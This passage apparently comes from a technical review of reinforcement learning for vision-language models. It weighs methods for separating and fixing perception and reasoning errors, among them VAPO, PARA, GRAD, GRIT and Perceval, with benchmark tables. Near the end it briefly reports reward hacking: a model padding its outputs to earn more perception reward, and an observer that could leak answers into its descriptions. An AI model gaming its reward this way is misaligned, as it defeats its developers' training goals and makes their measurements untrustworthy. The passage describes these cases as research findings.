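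The shares of failures that involve a misreading are uncertain. In this comparison, all 22 of the trained Qwen2-VL's failures involved one, but 72% did in the separate sample of 50 failures. That gap is too large to be due to chance, so the choice of problems or how the annotators applied the label must have affected the result.

Four of the eight additional correct answers Qwen2.5-VL gave after training relied on a misread figure. Such misreadings occurred in 37% of its correct answers before training and 39% after. For Qwen2-VL, the share was 21% before and 18% after. Pass@k would count these correct answers with misread figures as successes, but CoT-Pass@K would not.

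### A reward for reading the figure

Xiao and colleagues then rewarded correct readings directly. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the Geometry3K training problems, kept 1,442 problems with correct solutions, and used a text model to extract short visual facts from each solution, such as "GE = 10". During training, another language model judged which of these facts each response stated correctly. A response that stated three of four facts correctly earned 0.75 of the perception reward. This reward can favour responses with more accurate readings of the figure even when every answer in a group is wrong.

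With this reward, Qwen2.5-VL's reading improved on ten of the 50 problems and got worse on two, a significant change from the base model (p = 0.04). It read 30 figures correctly, compared with 24 after ordinary RLVR. However, Xiao and colleagues tested each trained model only against the base model, so they did not show that the perception reward worked better than the ordinary one.

Adding a perception reward and a penalty for repetitive text raised average accuracy on eight benchmarks from 50.6% with ordinary GRPO to 53.0%. With the penalty but no perception reward, the average was 51.7%, so the perception reward added about 1.4 points. Some of that gain could come from reasoning rather than perception, because ten of the 99 extracted facts the researchers examined required at least a little inference. The facts also came from a stronger model, which gave the training information that ordinary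 RLVR does not have.

### Losing track of the image

A model may read a figure correctly but still answer incorrectly because it stops using the image. In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) tested this in R1-OneVision, VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1. They interrupted each model's reasoning at commas, full stops and line breaks and asked for an immediate answer. Accuracy first rose as the models reasoned for longer, then levelled off or fell. On MMStar and HallusionBench, which depend heavily on visual detail, final accuracy was more than two points below its peak.

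The researchers used GPT-5 to classify Vision-R1's failures. It labelled 55.2% as perception errors, 33.1% as logical errors, and the rest as knowledge errors. The researchers called an error recoverable if the model had given the right answer when interrupted at any earlier point. They report a figure of 32.35% for recoverable perception errors. This is apparently a share of all failures, because they also say that most perception errors were recoverable. On that reading, about 59% of perception errors were recoverable.

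This measure is generous, as Tian and colleagues acknowledge, because each interruption gives the model another chance. On HallusionBench's yes-or-no questions, a wrong final answer counts as a recovery if the model gave the opposite answer at any earlier interruption, even by guessing. The fall in average accuracy is better evidence that long reasoning can do harm, because it is measured without picking the best stopping point for each question.

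To explain the harm, Tian and colleagues measured the share of Vision-R1's attention that went to the image tokens as it wrote. In the example they show, that share fell almost to zero. Some decline is inevitable as the text grows. If a model spread its attention evenly over 1,000 image tokens and 200 question tokens, the image would receive 83% of it at first, but only 31% after 2,000 tokens of reasoning.

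The researchers therefore also inserted the image again at four points in the reasoning, or added a sentence such as "I need to see the image". Both changes increased attention to the image and reduced the late loss of accuracy. Repeating the image worked better, raising final accuracy to about 1.5 points above that of uninterrupted reasoning. This supports the idea that the models were neglecting visual evidence they could still use.

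The experiment does not show that reinforcement learning caused the neglect. Tian and colleagues did not track how the base models' attention changed over chains of the same length, and two of the three trained models had also gone through supervised fine-tuning on written reasoning. Training that encourages longer chains might expose a weakness the base model already had.

### How VAPO scores visual memory

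Tian and colleagues' remedy, Vision-Anchored Policy Optimization (VAPO), tests how accurately the model reads the image throughout its reasoning. GPT-5 first writes equal numbers of true and false claims about each training image, without seeing the question. For the circle, the claims might be that GE is 10 and that GE is 16. VAPO then picks 20 random positions, called anchors, in a response. At each anchor, it takes the reasoning up to that point, adds a claim and asks the model whether the claim is true.

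The anchor score sₖ is 1 if the model judges the claim correctly and 0 otherwise. The perception reward is a weighted average of these scores:

R_perc = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ, where wₖ = exp(βaₖ/T)

Here aₖ is the position of the anchor, T is the length of the response, and β is 1.5 by default. Later anchors have more weight because the models tend to lose track of the image later in the response. With four anchors at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the response, the weights are 1.35, 1.82, 2.46 and 3.32. A model whose only mistake is at the first anchor scores 0.85, compared with 0.63 if the mistake is at the last.

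VAPO multiplies this score by 0.1 and adds it to the usual reward, but only if the final answer is correct. This condition keeps the model from earning the perception reward with very short, useless chains. But when every answer in a group is wrong, the group gets no signal from perception. If the model reads the circle perfectly but always makes the same mistake with the triangle, VAPO does not reward it for reading the circle. The perception reward can therefore improve how a model reaches answers it already gets right, but cannot help it reach a first correct answer.

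VAPO-Thinker-7B averaged 51.1% on six mathematical benchmarks, compared with 49.1% for Vision-R1, and 63.1% on four general ones, compared with 59.9%. The two models were trained differently, so the anchors may not explain the whole difference. In a cleaner comparison, Tian and colleagues varied the number of anchors from zero, which is ordinary GRPO, to 20, and accuracy rose until it levelled off near 20. Accuracy also kept rising along the VAPO model's reasoning chains, while the baseline's accuracy fell late in the chain.

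Early in VAPO training, the perception reward dropped sharply before it recovered. Tian and colleagues suggest that the model was then focusing on correct answers and formatting, which would fit a weak link between the answer reward and perception. But VAPO's anchors test whether a model can check a claim when asked, not whether it uses the evidence in its own reasoning.

### Replacing the model's eyes or its reasoning

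Errors can be traced by labelling them, which depends on someone's judgement of what went wrong, or by improving one part of the process and seeing whether the answer changes. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did both in *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization*. They attributed 51.3% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's errors on MathVista to perception. They then gave a text-only reasoning model captions in place of the images in ViRL39K. The reasoning model answered 66.1% of the questions correctly with captions from a 3-billion-parameter model, and 70.4%, 75.1% and 75.3% with captions from models of 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters.

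The reasoning model stayed the same, so better captions caused the improvement. But a larger captioner may also do some of the reasoning while it writes the caption, especially if it is given the question. The captioning method that Tu and colleagues describe for training does give the captioner the question.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Perception or Reasoning?*, avoid this by not showing the question to whichever model describes the image. Their method, Perception and Reasoning Attribution (PARA), starts with the set F of questions a model gets wrong. To test perception, PARA has a stronger model describe each image in detail. The original model then answers again, once from the description alone and once from both the description and the image. If either answer is correct, PARA counts the failure in the set P of recoverable perception failures.

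To test reasoning, the models swap roles. The original model describes the image, and the stronger model answers the question from that description. A correct answer places the failure in the set R of recoverable reasoning failures, but only if the stronger model can also answer from the image itself. Yang and colleagues repeat both tests with two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6-Luna, and pool the recoveries. The results are

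perceptual headroom = |P| / |F| and reasoning headroom = |R| / |F|

where the bars denote the number of questions in a set.

In one recovery, the question asks for real GDP where the demand and supply lines cross on an economics graph. Qwen3-VL-4B placed the crossing at 500 and chose that answer. When given GPT-5.6-Luna's description, which stated that each line passes through the point at 400, it chose 400, the correct answer. The model had correctly looked for the crossing but misread its position.

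### Failures that both repairs can fix

Yang and colleagues applied PARA to four models, using 200 questions from each of 17 benchmarks. The table shows some of the results for Qwen3-VL-4B. The last two columns are calculated from ratios the paper reports.

| Benchmark | Better description recovers | Stronger reasoner recovers | Both recover | Neither recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PerceptionBench | 42% | 13% | 7% | 52% |
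| BLINK | 54% | 24% | 15% | 37% |
| MME | 38% | 47% | 29% | 44% |
| MMMU | 46% | 57% | 32% | 29% |
| MATH-Vision | 32% | 30% | 20% | 58% |
| MathVerse | 20% | 29% | 15% | 66% |
| MathVista | 15% | 6% | 3% | 82% |

The two sets overlap, so PARA does not divide failures into perception errors and reasoning errors. On MMMU, the two headrooms add up to 103% because about a third of the failures are in both sets. A better description can make an easy inference unnecessary, and a stronger reasoner can sometimes reach the right answer despite a vague or mistaken description.

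The main cause of failure also depends on the model. On MME, reasoning headroom exceeds perceptual headroom for both Qwen models, but for Gemma-3-27B perceptual headroom is larger (79% versus 51%). On MathVista, which is known as a reasoning test, perceptual headroom is larger for all four models. But neither repair recovers most of the MathVista failures, so PARA does not establish what causes them.

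Descriptions omit detail, which could explain some of these unrecovered failures. A stronger model that describes an image without knowing the question may leave out the one length needed to answer it. To measure this loss, Yang and colleagues had each model answer from its own description instead of the image. Average accuracy fell by only 0.1 to 3.4 points, and scores on individual benchmarks stayed close to the originals. This supports the method on these benchmarks, although a model could score similarly both ways while solving different questions.

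Perceptual headroom may also look larger than reasoning headroom partly because the perception test allows more attempts. It gives a model up to four new chances, one for each combination of two describers and two kinds of input, while the reasoning test gives two. With four answer options, guessing alone would succeed at least once 68% of the time in the perception test and 44% in the reasoning test. Yang and colleagues do not report how many failures a model would correct if it tried again without help.

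### Whether training helps less when perception is the obstacle

Yang and colleagues report that reinforcement learning produced smaller gains on benchmarks with more perceptual headroom before training, across two model sizes and two algorithms. The table shows the GRPO results for two Qwen3-VL models, with each gain as a percentage of the original score.

| Benchmark | Perceptual headroom, 2 billion parameters | Gain, 2 billion parameters | Perceptual headroom, 4 billion parameters | Gain, 4 billion parameters |
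|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-Vision | 22% | 34% | 32% | 22% |
| MMMU | 41% | 5% | 46% | 3% |
| PerceptionBench | 43% | −6% | 42% | 4% |
| MMMU-Pro | 46% | 11% | 43% | 6% |
| VisNumBench | 54% | 1% | 54% | 5% |
| MME | 55% | 8% | 38% | 0% |
| ScienceQA | 73% | 2% | 70% | 2% |

MATH-Vision has the lowest perceptual headroom and by far the largest gain at both sizes. Without it, the downward trend disappears for both models. Relative gains also tend to be larger on benchmarks with low starting scores. The smaller model began at 13.5% on MATH-Vision, so an increase of 4.6 points is a relative gain of 34%. It began at 86.1% on ScienceQA, so even a perfect score would have been a relative gain of only 16%. The ScienceQA headroom estimate is also imprecise, because the larger model answers about 92% of the questions correctly, leaving fewer than 20 failures in a sample of 200.

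The results are consistent with RLVR helping reasoning more than perception, but they are weak evidence for a general relationship. The same researchers also measured headroom after training and found that GRPO reduced the 4-billion-parameter model's perceptual headroom on only two of the seven benchmarks. As in Xiao and colleagues' table, perception can account for a larger share of failures after training simply because training has fixed other failures. Yang and colleagues conclude that training should act directly on the model's attention to the image, and they propose a method called GRAD to do this.

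### Following a line through a tangle

Most of these benchmarks mix perception with mathematics or factual knowledge. *Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tries to leave out the mathematics and factual knowledge. Its 388 questions test skills that children acquire early, such as finding a matching shape, imagining a folded cube or following a line through a tangle. Adults averaged 94.1%.

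The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking with GRPO on 1,400 similar examples and tested it three times on every question before and after training.

| Skill | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained discrimination | 12.7% | 19.4% | +6.7 |
| Visual tracking | 10.8% | 9.6% | −1.2 |
| Spatial perception | 15.0% | 20.9% | +5.9 |
| Visual pattern recognition | 15.0% | 20.9% | +5.9 |
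| Overall | 13.1% | 17.9% | +4.8 |

Reinforcement learning improved several visual skills but not visual tracking, and the model remained far below human performance. One tracking task requires following lines from a plastic cup, a newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the strongest model in the original comparison, switched lines at a crossing and matched the cup and the apple core to each other's bins.

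Chen and colleagues blame a "verbalization bottleneck". In their view, the model turns visual information into language before it reasons, and a winding line is hard to describe in words. RLVR encourages longer and better organised written reasoning, so it helps least on tasks that depend on visual details that are hard to describe.

The results have other possible explanations. The tracking category has 83 questions, so a fall of 1.2 points is one fewer correct answer per test. Within the category, accuracy rose from 5.6% to 13.9% on metro maps (12 questions) but fell from 12.3% to 3.5% on connecting lines (19 questions). Each of these changes amounts to one or two answers.

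On another tracking task, lines observation, the model failed all 27 attempts before training and all 27 after. If it did as badly on similar training questions, GRPO would have had almost no correct answers to reinforce. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which also answered in words, scored 83.3% on the same task, so having to answer in language does not make the task impossible. A smaller model may still lack the visual information or be unable to use it.

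Chen and colleagues did not measure pass@k at large k, so it is unknown whether the overall gain included any new coverage.

### Errors in the strongest current models

Visual perception is still a weakness of frontier models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 short questions that most people find easy. One shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter in each word. Another asks how many of the mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these questions than with those about text and symbols.

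That percentage partly reflects how the researchers chose the questions. At least one of five earlier models had to get each question, or the question it was adapted from, wrong, and people had to find such an error surprising. A test with fewer or easier pictures would have had a lower share of perception errors. Kelly and colleagues also compared finished models rather than the same model before and after reinforcement learning, so their results do not show which training stage was responsible for the errors.

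The best models' errors came mostly from inconsistency. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The top five models scored 100% when success in any of four attempts was enough, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed in every attempt at every variant. The models could already find the right answers on these elementary tasks, so reweighting alone could remove most of their errors by making those answers more frequent.

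On harder visual tests, missing abilities are a more plausible source of errors. *HumanSightBench* (2026) reports that eight models, each given three attempts, all failed the same 461 of its 2,876 perception questions. This count predates the addition of GPT-6-Astra to the benchmark. If every model had a 10% chance of success on each attempt at a question, all 24 attempts would fail only 8% of the time. So the models' success rates on many of these questions are probably very low, though not necessarily zero.

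The share of errors attributed to reasoning also depends on where the line between perception and reasoning is drawn. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classifies 8,573 failures by 24 models on tasks that call for visual intuition. It attributes 53% to perception, 41% to "latent inference" and 5% to reasoning. Latent inference covers things the image implies but does not show, such as how many objects are hidden behind an obstacle or what happened a moment earlier. Counting these failures as reasoning errors would raise the share for reasoning to 46%, close to that for perception.

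## Which training stage should correct which error

A developer who finds a misread figure in a model's reasoning could add similar images to pretraining, fine-tune the model on worked examples, or run more reinforcement learning. The best choice depends on why the step fails. Tests from the experiments on coverage, blind training and encoders can be combined into a procedure for finding out:

1. Find the first wrong step in a failed response, since later errors may follow from it.
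2. Write a probe question that asks for this step alone, and prepare many versions with different images. If the step is an inference, supply the correct evidence as text.
3. Sample the base model many times on each version, and accept a correct answer in any format.
4. Estimate how many versions the model would solve by guessing, and subtract them.
5. If almost nothing remains for a perception step, train a simple classifier on the image tokens to see whether they contain the answer.

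### Subtracting the guesses

If one guess succeeds with probability g, then k guesses include a correct one with probability f = 1 − (1 − g)^k. Suppose that the model can solve a share s of the probes within k attempts and guesses on the rest. Its observed coverage c is then s + (1 − s)f, so

s = (c − f) / (1 − f)

This correction fails when f is close to 1. With multiple-choice questions f gets there quickly, so probes need answers with many possible values. Because models don't guess uniformly, it is safer to measure f by sampling the model with a grey canvas in place of the image.

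The base model in the Ariadne maze experiment had a negative s, meaning it did worse than chance. This suggests a habit such as writing too few moves, which a few examples of the answer format might correct.

| Result on the probes | Training to try | Closest experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no coverage, and the classifier fails | Pretraining on such images, or tuning the vision encoder | Gao and colleagues' hidden words |
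| Almost no coverage, but the classifier succeeds | Supervised examples, distillation or a reward for partial progress | Jeddi and colleagues' blood cells, Shen and colleagues' mazes |
| Low but real coverage | RLVR on questions that require looking | Ye and colleagues' coordinate plots |
| Coverage at high k falls during training | A diversity term or an earlier stop | Tian and colleagues' MUPO, Yue and colleagues' text checkpoints |

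Using RLVR when coverage is low but real has the best support, because Ye and colleagues' experiment included a blind control. The evidence for the other rows is less complete. Gao and colleagues did not train a classifier on the original features, and Shen and colleagues ran no comparison without partial credit. Tian and colleagues tested MUPO with only a few attempts, and the evidence for stopping earlier comes from text-only research. None of these teams used probe results to choose a training method, so the procedure as a whole remains a proposal.

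### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a model answers questions about photographs of control panels, such as how far the reading on gauge B is below a limit of 200. The model has to find gauge B, read its needle and subtract. For each step, a developer prepares 200 versions of a probe and samples the model 64 times on each version. All the results in this example are invented.

| Step | Probe | Success per attempt | Coverage from guessing | Observed coverage | Corrected coverage |
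|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find gauge B | Give the four-digit code printed under gauge B | 22% | 0.6% | 88% | 88% |
| Read the needle | Read the only gauge in a cropped photograph, from 0 to 199 | 0.5% | 27% | 30% | 4% |
| Subtract | Subtract a reading given in the text from 200 | 97% | 27% | 100% | 100% |

Subtraction needs no further training. The model can find gauge B but often fails to, so this step suits RLVR. For reading the needle, the corrected coverage of 4% is within the margin of error for 200 photographs, so the model may only be guessing.

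The developer therefore trains a classifier on the image tokens from other cropped photographs. If the classifier reads most needles correctly, the language model already receives the information and needs examples of how to use it. If the classifier does no better than chance, the encoder probably needs training. Fine-tuning only the language model on correct readings would then teach it to state values it cannot get from the image.

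The order of these repairs matters. The model currently answers a whole question correctly about 0.1% of the time (0.22 × 0.005 × 0.97), if we ignore lucky final answers. Fewer than 1% of groups of eight answers would contain a correct one, so GRPO would have almost nothing to learn from. If supervised examples raised needle reading to 60%, the model would answer 13% of whole questions correctly, and two thirds of the groups would contain both correct and incorrect answers. RLVR could then improve the search for gauge B.

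The developer repeats the probes during this run. After 100 steps, the model finds gauge B in 70% of single attempts and at least once on 180 of the 200 panels. After 300 steps, it succeeds in 74% of single attempts but at least once on only 162 panels, having lost 22 and gained four. A split that uneven would occur by chance about one time in 2,000. The developer could keep the earlier checkpoint or repeat the run with a diversity term.

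### Supervised examples before reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning makes most sense for behaviour the base model rarely shows. *ImagineAgent* (2026) describes a model that uses visual tools to recognise how people interact with objects. When its developers applied reinforcement learning directly, the model gradually stopped calling the tools, so they fine-tuned it on worked examples first.

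Examples can also teach a format that makes finer rewards possible. *StructReward* (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 solutions whose numbered steps each had a boxed result. A program can then compare individual steps with a reference solution. This kind of fine-tuning makes the model's steps easier to check, but need not teach it any new reasoning.

Preparation can also do lasting harm. *VideoAuto-R1* (2026) compares four ways of training Qwen2.5-VL on questions about videos.

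| Training | VideoMME | MVBench | VideoMMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | 67.1 | 54.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.1 | 64.0 | 53.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 66.1 | 71.2 | 56.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 61.7 | 64.3 | 53.5 |

Fine-tuning lowered all three scores, and reinforcement learning afterwards did not restore any of them to its starting level. The developers argue that current base models already know the answer format and much of the subject matter, and that written reasoning chains are expensive to collect and often noisy. The experiment used only one set of chains, and it used videos rather than still images, so it does not show that fine-tuning before reinforcement learning is always harmful.

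Results on still images are also mixed. *iVGR* (2026) reports uneven scores after supervised preparation and suggests that the models forgot some general skills. *Reinforcing Dual-Path Reasoning in Spatial Vision Language Models* (2026) warns that chains written by expert models may contain hallucinations. The team therefore checked the chains and mixed them with other tasks, such as drawing a box around a described object. The full set had about a million examples, so such preparation can be a large training stage.

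*Faithful-MR1* (2026) uses supervised examples to teach the model where to look. Before reasoning, the model produces a special token whose attention should fall on image regions that annotators have marked as relevant. If s is the share of the token's attention on those regions, training minimises

−0.8 log s − 0.2 log(1 − s)

which is lowest at s = 0.8. Reinforcement learning then rewards correct answers that attend strongly to the image at the words that change most when the marked regions are hidden. With 6,000 supervised examples and 13,200 for reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 51.3% on seven benchmarks, compared with 45.5% before training and 47.9% after GRPO on the same 19,200 examples. The marked regions gave the model extra information, however, and the reinforcement learning stage also differed from GRPO, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of preparation.

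*Faithful-MR1* also points out that a model may read a value correctly and contradict it later in its reasoning, which a separate probe would miss. To detect this, the developer can insert the probe at several points in the model's response, much as VAPO does with its true-or-false claims.

### Training perception before visual reasoning

If perception and reasoning both have low but nonzero success rates, reinforcement learning could train them together or one after the other. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Seeing to Thinking*, compared the two approaches using GRPO. Their staged models trained on perception questions for 90 steps, text mathematics for 375 and visual reasoning for 465. The merged models trained on the same data, shuffled together, for the same total of 930 steps.

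A language model wrote the four-option perception questions from detailed captions of photographs, asking, for example, how many streetlamps are reflected in a river. The researchers kept questions that a model answered wrongly from the image but correctly from the caption. This filter is the perception probe with only one attempt, so it cannot separate questions the model rarely answers correctly from the image from those it never does. The four options also give GRPO a signal when the model is only guessing, since 76% of groups of five random guesses would contain both correct and incorrect answers.

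| Model | Training | Visual mathematics | Perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None | 37.0% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Merged | 40.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Perception, text, visual reasoning | 42.3% | 77.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Text, perception, visual reasoning | 42.9% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Visual reasoning, text, perception | 37.7% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | None | 45.2% | 79.2% |
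| Qwen3-VL-8B | Merged | 49.6% | 79.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Perception, text, visual reasoning | 51.1% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Text, perception, visual reasoning | 50.8% | 80.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Visual reasoning, text, perception | 50.0% | 79.6% |

Each column averages four benchmarks. Staged training beat merged training by about 1.5 points on visual mathematics for both models. Reversing the stages removed most of the gain for the 7-billion-parameter model but lowered the other model's score by only about a point. Wu and colleagues conclude that perception should come before visual reasoning, but their results also fit the simpler explanation that visual reasoning should come last. The reversed runs ended with narrow four-option questions, which may have weakened skills learned in the earlier stages.

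A shorter comparison better isolates the effect of the perception stage. On six benchmarks, Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 67.3% after the visual reasoning stage alone and 68.3% when the perception stage came first. Adding the text stage between them brought no further gain. The perception stage was therefore useful for its length, but its effect was small. Across 15 benchmarks, with evaluations repeated three times, staged training beat merged training by an average of 1.6 points for the older model and 2.8 for the newer one. Repeating the evaluations reduces noise in the tests but does not show how much the results would vary between training runs.

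Freezing the vision encoder throughout staged training changed either model's average on six benchmarks by less than a point, so most of these gains seem to have come from better use of information already in the encoder's output. RLVR should be able to correct failures to use such information.

Wu and colleagues also counted perception errors in 3,044 responses. Qwen3-VL-8B made 857 before training, 805 after merged training and 781 after staged training. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the responses and agreed with people on 33 of 40 checks. The judge's published prompt contains the question, the response and the correct answer but no image. Given the judge's accuracy, the 24-error difference between merged and staged training is weak evidence that staging improved perception.

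Replacing the first stage with supervised fine-tuning on captions left the 7-billion-parameter model at 37.0% on visual mathematics, the same as before any training. The other model scored 51.1% with either method. Supervised preparation again did not help, although this comparison changes the training material as well as the method.

The researchers also sampled Qwen3-VL-8B 16 times on each training question and used the results to sort the questions from easy to hard. On seven benchmarks, merged training averaged 58.6%, staging alone 60.5% and sorting alone 60.4%. Sorting the questions within each stage gave 63.0%. Repeated sampling can therefore help order the training questions as well as choose the training method.

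### Copying attention from the best answer

GRAD, short for group-relative attention distillation, tries to improve perception within an ordinary GRPO run. Yang and colleagues start from the idea that the best answer in a group can show the others where to look. GRAD selects the response with the highest reward, or the shortest if several tie, and averages its attention to each part of the image. It then adds a penalty to the training loss that is proportional to the average of

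max(−Aᵢ, 0) × D(pᵢ, p\*)

over the responses with negative advantages. Here Aᵢ is the advantage of response i, pᵢ is its distribution of attention over the image, and p\* is the best response's distribution. D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. If one of eight answers is correct, each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.38, so its difference from the best answer counts with a weight of 0.38.

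The researchers compared GRAD with GRPO and three other methods. Vision-SR1 adds a perception reward. VPPO, from *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), concentrates updates on the tokens that depend most on the image. OPAD also acts on attention, but it preserves the attention patterns of successful responses and pushes the model away from those of unsuccessful ones.

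| Training | PerceptionBench, 2 billion parameters | Seven-benchmark average, 2 billion | PerceptionBench, 4 billion parameters | Seven-benchmark average, 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7 | 44.0 | 24.8 | 54.6 |
| GRPO | 21.3 | 46.5 | 25.7 | 57.0 |
| Vision-SR1 | 23.7 | 47.9 | 29.1 | 58.2 |
| VPPO | 22.8 | 47.3 | 25.9 | 57.5 |
| OPAD | 20.3 | 46.1 | 25.1 | 57.3 |
| GRAD | 24.4 | 49.4 | 27.9 | 59.5 |

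With Qwen3-VL-2B, GRPO raised the average score but lowered the PerceptionBench score, while GRAD raised both. GRAD also had the highest average at 4 billion parameters, but Vision-SR1 did better on PerceptionBench. By the PARA measure, GRAD reduced the larger model's perceptual headroom on five of the seven benchmarks, while GRPO reduced it on two. All the runs used one random seed, so small differences between methods may not be reliable.

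GRAD's results depend on which response it copies. When the researchers chose that response at random, the smaller model's PerceptionBench score fell to 19.1 and its average to 45.5, both below plain GRPO. A lucky guess could cause a similar problem, because GRAD would copy its attention even if that attention was on the wrong part of the image. GRAD also has no effect when all the rewards in a group are equal, so it suits steps with low but nonzero coverage and cannot produce a first success.

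### Credit for individual tokens and claims

GRPO also reinforces misreadings in responses that reach the right answer. *GRIT* (Cho, Bae and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such misreadings were in 600 correct responses from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. For text-heavy images, 35.3% of correct responses contained a misreading when the question required reasoning. The share was 4.7% when the question only required finding a value, because misreading the value usually makes the answer wrong.

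GRIT is designed to withhold credit from the misread parts of correct responses. Cho and colleagues found that tokens in misreadings tend to attend less to the image and spread that attention more widely. In each correct response, GRIT takes the half of the tokens with the least attention to the image and, from those, the half with the most scattered attention. It leaves these tokens out of the update unless they are punctuation, mathematical operators or formatting marks. A separate reward favours correct responses with stronger and more focused attention overall.

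| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | OCR-Reasoning | GRIT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6% | 66.0% |
| GRPO | 19.0% | 63.9% |
| DAPO | 19.6% | 64.7% |
| DAPO, random tokens left out | 19.5% | 62.4% |
| DAPO, GRIT's choice of tokens left out | 24.0% | 74.9% |
| Full GRIT, with the attention reward | 25.5% | 77.7% |

The random control shows that the choice of tokens matters. GRIT also improved the reasoning itself. GRIT-Bench consists of text documents turned into images, so a judge can compare each reasoning step with the original text. The share of faithful steps, after a penalty for unsupported claims, rose from 77.6% before training to 83.5% with GRIT, but fell to 74.8% with GRPO.

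Still, low attention is only a rough sign of a misreading. GRIT leaves out up to a quarter of the tokens in every correct response, but about 65% of the correct responses in the text-heavy reasoning sample contained no misreading, so many of the omitted tokens must be harmless. Some of the gain may therefore come from concentrating the update on tokens that use the image.

A process reward model judges individual steps instead of only the final answer. Min, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models*, trained one called Perceval to compare each visual claim in a response with the image and list the false ones. Its training examples came from a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which checked responses by Qwen2.5-VL. For each token in a false claim, the advantage A becomes

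A − α|A|

where α is between 0 and 1. Take the group with one correct answer in eight, and let α be 0.5. A false claim in the correct response keeps an advantage of +1.32 instead of +2.65, and one in a wrong response gets −0.57 instead of −0.38. Even at α = 1, a misreading in a correct response gets no credit but no penalty either. If all the answers in a group are wrong and earn equal rewards, A is zero and Perceval adds nothing.

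With a 3-billion-parameter model, Min and colleagues report average gains over GRPO of about 4 points on finding details in large images, 3 on mathematics and charts, and 1 on other perception tests. They applied Perceval only to perception questions, so the improvement in mathematics suggests that reading images more accurately helped there too. One of the largest gains, from 86.95% to 90.43% on a part of the V\* benchmark, matches a change from 100 to 104 correct answers out of 115.

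GRIT needs no outside judge, but it does not check whether a claim is true. Perceval does, though it can repeat the mistakes of the model that labelled its training data. Their gains are not directly comparable because the training data and tests differed. Both still depend on reward differences within a group, so they refine RLVR for steps the model can already perform and do not replace supervised examples or partial credit.

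A perception error also does not mean that training should update only perception tokens. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on Geometry3K in *Bridging Perception and Reasoning*, identifying perception tokens by how much their probability changed without the image, and reasoning tokens by how uncertain the model was when it wrote them. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 46.2% on MathVerse before training, 50.8% after ordinary GRPO, and 50.7% after training on only the top 30% of reasoning tokens. Training on only the top 30% of perception tokens lowered the score to 44.9%.

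Using both kinds, with perception weighted half as much as reasoning, raised the score to 53.0%. Weighting perception 1.5 times as much as reasoning lowered it to 49.6%. These results are compatible with a separate perception stage, because Wu and colleagues selected questions about perception but trained on every token in the responses.

### When a reward for the final answer is enough

Better questions may remove much of the need for step-level rewards. If a question asks only for a value in the image, rewarding the final answer is almost the same as rewarding a correct reading, as the 4.7% misreading rate suggests. Wu and colleagues used only answer and format rewards in their perception stage. Ye and colleagues' plots are stronger evidence because an ordinary reward was enough even when the plots made up only a third of the training questions.

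Final answers can also provide a separate signal for perception. In *Seeing with You*, Miao, Jia and colleagues (2026) had one model act as both observer and solver. The observer writes four descriptions of the evidence in an image, and the solver answers the question several times from each one. The observer's reward for each description is the share of those answers that are correct. In the circle problem, a description that gives GE as 10 might lead to six correct answers out of eight and receive a reward of 0.75, while one that gives GE as 16 might receive 0.

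For the first 40 steps, the solver does not see the image, so it has to use the descriptions. With this restriction, Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 49.6% on eight benchmarks, compared with 47.2% without it and 45.5% with ordinary GRPO. The full method reduced perception errors on WeMath by 39.2%, as judged by GPT-5.1, compared with 7.6% for GRPO. Its lead over DAPO on WeMath grew from 3.5 points with one attempt to 7.3 with 32. Miao and colleagues did not include the base model in that comparison, so it does not show whether coverage grew.

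In this method, the observer can earn a high reward by putting the answer in the description, so a second language model checks for leaked answers and cancels the reward when it finds one. The model in *Perception Before Reasoning* (2025) exploited a perception reward in another way, by writing excessively long outputs that earned more reward for matching the image and expected keywords.

A judge that is usually right can still discourage correct readings. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 visual claims are false, and that the judge flags 80% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones. It would flag 80 false claims and 90 true ones, so more than half of the penalties would fall on correct readings. Before using such a judge in training, a developer should have people check a sample of the claims it flags.
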